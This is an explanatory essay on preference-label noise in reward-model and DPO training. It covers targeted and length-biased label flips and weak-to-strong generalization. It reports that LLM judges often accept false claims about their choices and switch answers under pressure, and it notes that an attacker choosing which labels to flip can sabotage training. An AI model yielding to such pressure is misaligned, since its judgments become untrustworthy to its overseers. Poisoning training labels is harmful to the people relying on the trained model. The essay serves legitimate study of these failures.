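Weakly held preferences don't necessarily produce shared errors, because raters who waver independently make random errors that average out. Wu argues, citing other research, that wording and presentation push preferences in consistent directions, but the choice-blindness experiment didn't test whether different people make the same errors.

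Replacing human raters with language models may make errors more uniform, because one model can label an entire dataset. Wu asked 15 models to judge 200 pairs of responses, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Several relied on rereading their own explanations to reject the claim. When the models gave their choices without explanations, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

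Pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. Labelling systems don't normally challenge a judge's choices, so this result doesn't measure errors in existing datasets. But a judge this easily swayed could repeat the same error across many pairs if its instructions or the responses hint at which answer someone wants.

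### Reversing the closest pairs or the clearest pairs

Wu also tested whether it matters which preference labels are wrong. Besides flipping labels at random, Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of training pairs with the smallest reward margins, or the 30% with the largest. The table shows how often the resulting DeBERTa reward model ranked test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels.

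| Training labels reversed | Test pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|
| 30%, chosen at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, chosen at random | 44% |

Reversing the labels on the closest pairs did nearly as much damage as randomizing every label, and almost eliminated the average margin in both DeBERTa and Gemma. Most of the margin remained when the labels on the clearest pairs were reversed instead. Since people and language models are probably least reliable on close pairs, Wu concludes that realistic errors are much more harmful than random flips at the same rate.

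The result is surprising because a simple calculation predicts the opposite. At the start of training, every pair has about the same weight in a reward model's updates, and in a linear model each pair contributes to the correct direction in proportion to its true margin. If margins follow a normal distribution, the closest 30% of pairs account for 7% of the total contribution and the clearest 30% for 58%. Reversing the labels of the closest pairs should therefore leave 86% of the original signal, while reversing those of the clearest should make the signal slightly negative.

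Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to learning. This is true of correctly labelled pairs once a model has learned the general pattern, because clear pairs then produce small gradients. But a clear pair with a reversed label produces a larger gradient than any close pair. One possible explanation, which Wu didn't test, is that the clearest pairs shared some obvious feature, so the network could treat them as exceptions and learn normally from the rest.

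The experiment is good evidence that where errors fall matters, but weaker evidence that errors on close pairs are the worst kind. It used one dataset, in which perhaps a quarter of the labels were already wrong, and it reversed every selected label, whereas real raters who struggle with close pairs would label about half of them correctly.

### Why the type of noise hardly mattered to Gao and colleagues

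Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between random flips and noise concentrated on close pairs, which seems to contradict Wu. The difference lies in how they made the errors. Write Δ for the gap in gold score between the better and the worse response. The chance of a correct label was then:

- 1 − ε with random flips
- σ(Δ/τ) with stochastic noise at temperature τ
- Φ(Δ/(s√2)) with Gaussian noise, if both scores receive independent errors with standard deviation s and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

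Each of these probabilities is above one half whenever Δ is positive and ε is below 50%. A close pair might get the right label only 51% of the time, but no group of pairs got the wrong label more often than the right one. With enough data, a model could therefore learn the correct order under all three kinds of noise, although the amount of data needed would differ.

Wu's targeted swaps made every label wrong within one group of pairs. Both experiments can have a 30% error rate overall, but only Wu's has a group where most labels are wrong. "Noise that depends on the example" therefore covers both uncertainty about hard cases and mistakes that most raters make, but collecting more labels can resolve only the uncertainty.

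### Flips that favour shorter responses

A simple bias can do great damage even when most labels are correct. *Learning Where It Matters* compares flipping preference labels at random with flipping them based on response length, which creates a false preference for shorter responses. It reports results for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with DPO, Dr. DPO and the paper's own method, GAPO. The table shows how many test pairs each model's implicit reward ranked correctly.

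| Method and type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO, by length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO, random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

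Length-dependent flips at a 10% rate harmed DPO more than random flips at 40%. The length-dependent flips removed 87% of its accuracy above chance, while the random flips removed 47%. DPO's accuracy rose slightly when the rate of length-dependent flips increased to 20%, so differences of two or three points probably mean little, but the gap between the two types of flip is much larger.

A small number of flips can have this effect because they all point the same way. Suppose the longer response is preferred in 55% of pairs. Flipping 10% of all labels, all from those pairs, lowers the figure to 45%. The other 90% of labels are unchanged, but the shorter response is now preferred in most pairs. Length is also much easier for a network to detect than accuracy or helpfulness, so the network can learn the false preference for shorter responses first.

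Dr. DPO did worst from 20% upwards and ended well below chance, meaning it had learned to prefer the worse response more often than not. Giving low weight to pairs that contradict the model helps against random flips but can make shared errors worse. Once a model has learned that shorter is better, correct labels on long, good responses look like mistakes, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight.

GAPO is meant to avoid this by giving less weight to pairs whose margins are fragile. For each batch, it finds the small change to the model's parameters that most reduces the average margin, then measures how far each pair's margin falls under that change. With length-dependent flips, GAPO did better than DPO at flip rates up to 30%, but at 40% both scored 52%.

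GAPO is also only modestly good at detecting wrong labels. In a test where 20% of the preference labels were flipped at random, flipped pairs received 17% less weight than correct ones on average. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30% were flipped, so most had correct labels.

These flips follow a rule that the researchers chose, and natural biases may be weaker or harder to learn. Still, the results show that "robust to 40% flips" applies only to random flips. An attacker who can reverse labels can also use a rule to choose which ones to reverse, so tolerance of random errors gives little protection against sabotage.

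### Whether strong models copy a weak supervisor's errors

Even if ratings contain shared errors, a model might learn what the raters were trying to judge rather than how they judge it. Paul Christiano illustrated the difference in 2015 with systems that label videos. A system that predicts which label a person would give might label a video "apple" because the video offers the viewer $100 to do so. The bribe has no effect on a system that works out what the video shows. Simplicia hopes that language models are more like the second system, because they learn so much about the world before anyone rates their answers.

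Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a version of this question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct labels too. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

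(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − student's supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on the supervisor's labels scores 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, then the student trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered a third of the gap.

The larger models usually did better than their supervisors, so they could not have copied every error. The gain depended heavily on the task. For reward models, the closest case to preference training, ordinary training typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

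Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the paper's figures on language tasks. In rough numbers for a middling case, the supervisor was right 60% of the time. The student agreed with it on 90% of the examples the supervisor got right and 70% of those the supervisor got wrong. The student was therefore wrong on 34% of all examples, made up of 6% where the supervisor was right and 28% where the supervisor was also wrong. On a pessimistic reading, those 28 points come from copying the supervisor, so copying is already the main obstacle.

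That reading overstates the amount of copying. Some examples are hard for both models, and the student would have got some of them wrong even if it had been trained on correct labels. These tasks also had only two possible answers, so whenever both models are wrong, they give the same answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a student trained on correct labels would still miss 45% of the examples that the supervisor gets wrong. That would account for 18 of the 28 points, leaving 10 that the supervisor's labels could have caused. Agreement on errors is therefore not enough to measure copying.

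The trend with student size is more informative. With the supervisor held fixed, larger students agreed with its mistakes less often. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models always copy errors more faithfully. But part of the decline would occur anyway, because larger models make fewer mistakes and so share fewer with the supervisor.

In the same paper, Burns and colleagues also varied how easily the student could predict the supervisor's errors, which bears more directly on the dispute. The student could do much better than its labels when the errors were random, but it learned the errors too when it could easily predict them from the features available to it. In the image experiments, random errors also averaged out, and systematic errors did little harm until the wrong label was about as common as the correct one. Errors that a student can reliably predict are past that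 point, because the wrong label is then the most common one for a recognisable kind of example.

A small model's mistakes may therefore be a poor substitute for human ones. Many come from a lack of knowledge and may look almost random to a larger model. Human mistakes could be easier to predict, because a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text by people who share the raters' habits and biases. Burns and colleagues raised this problem themselves. A strong student that ignores a weak model's errors could still learn the errors of its human raters.
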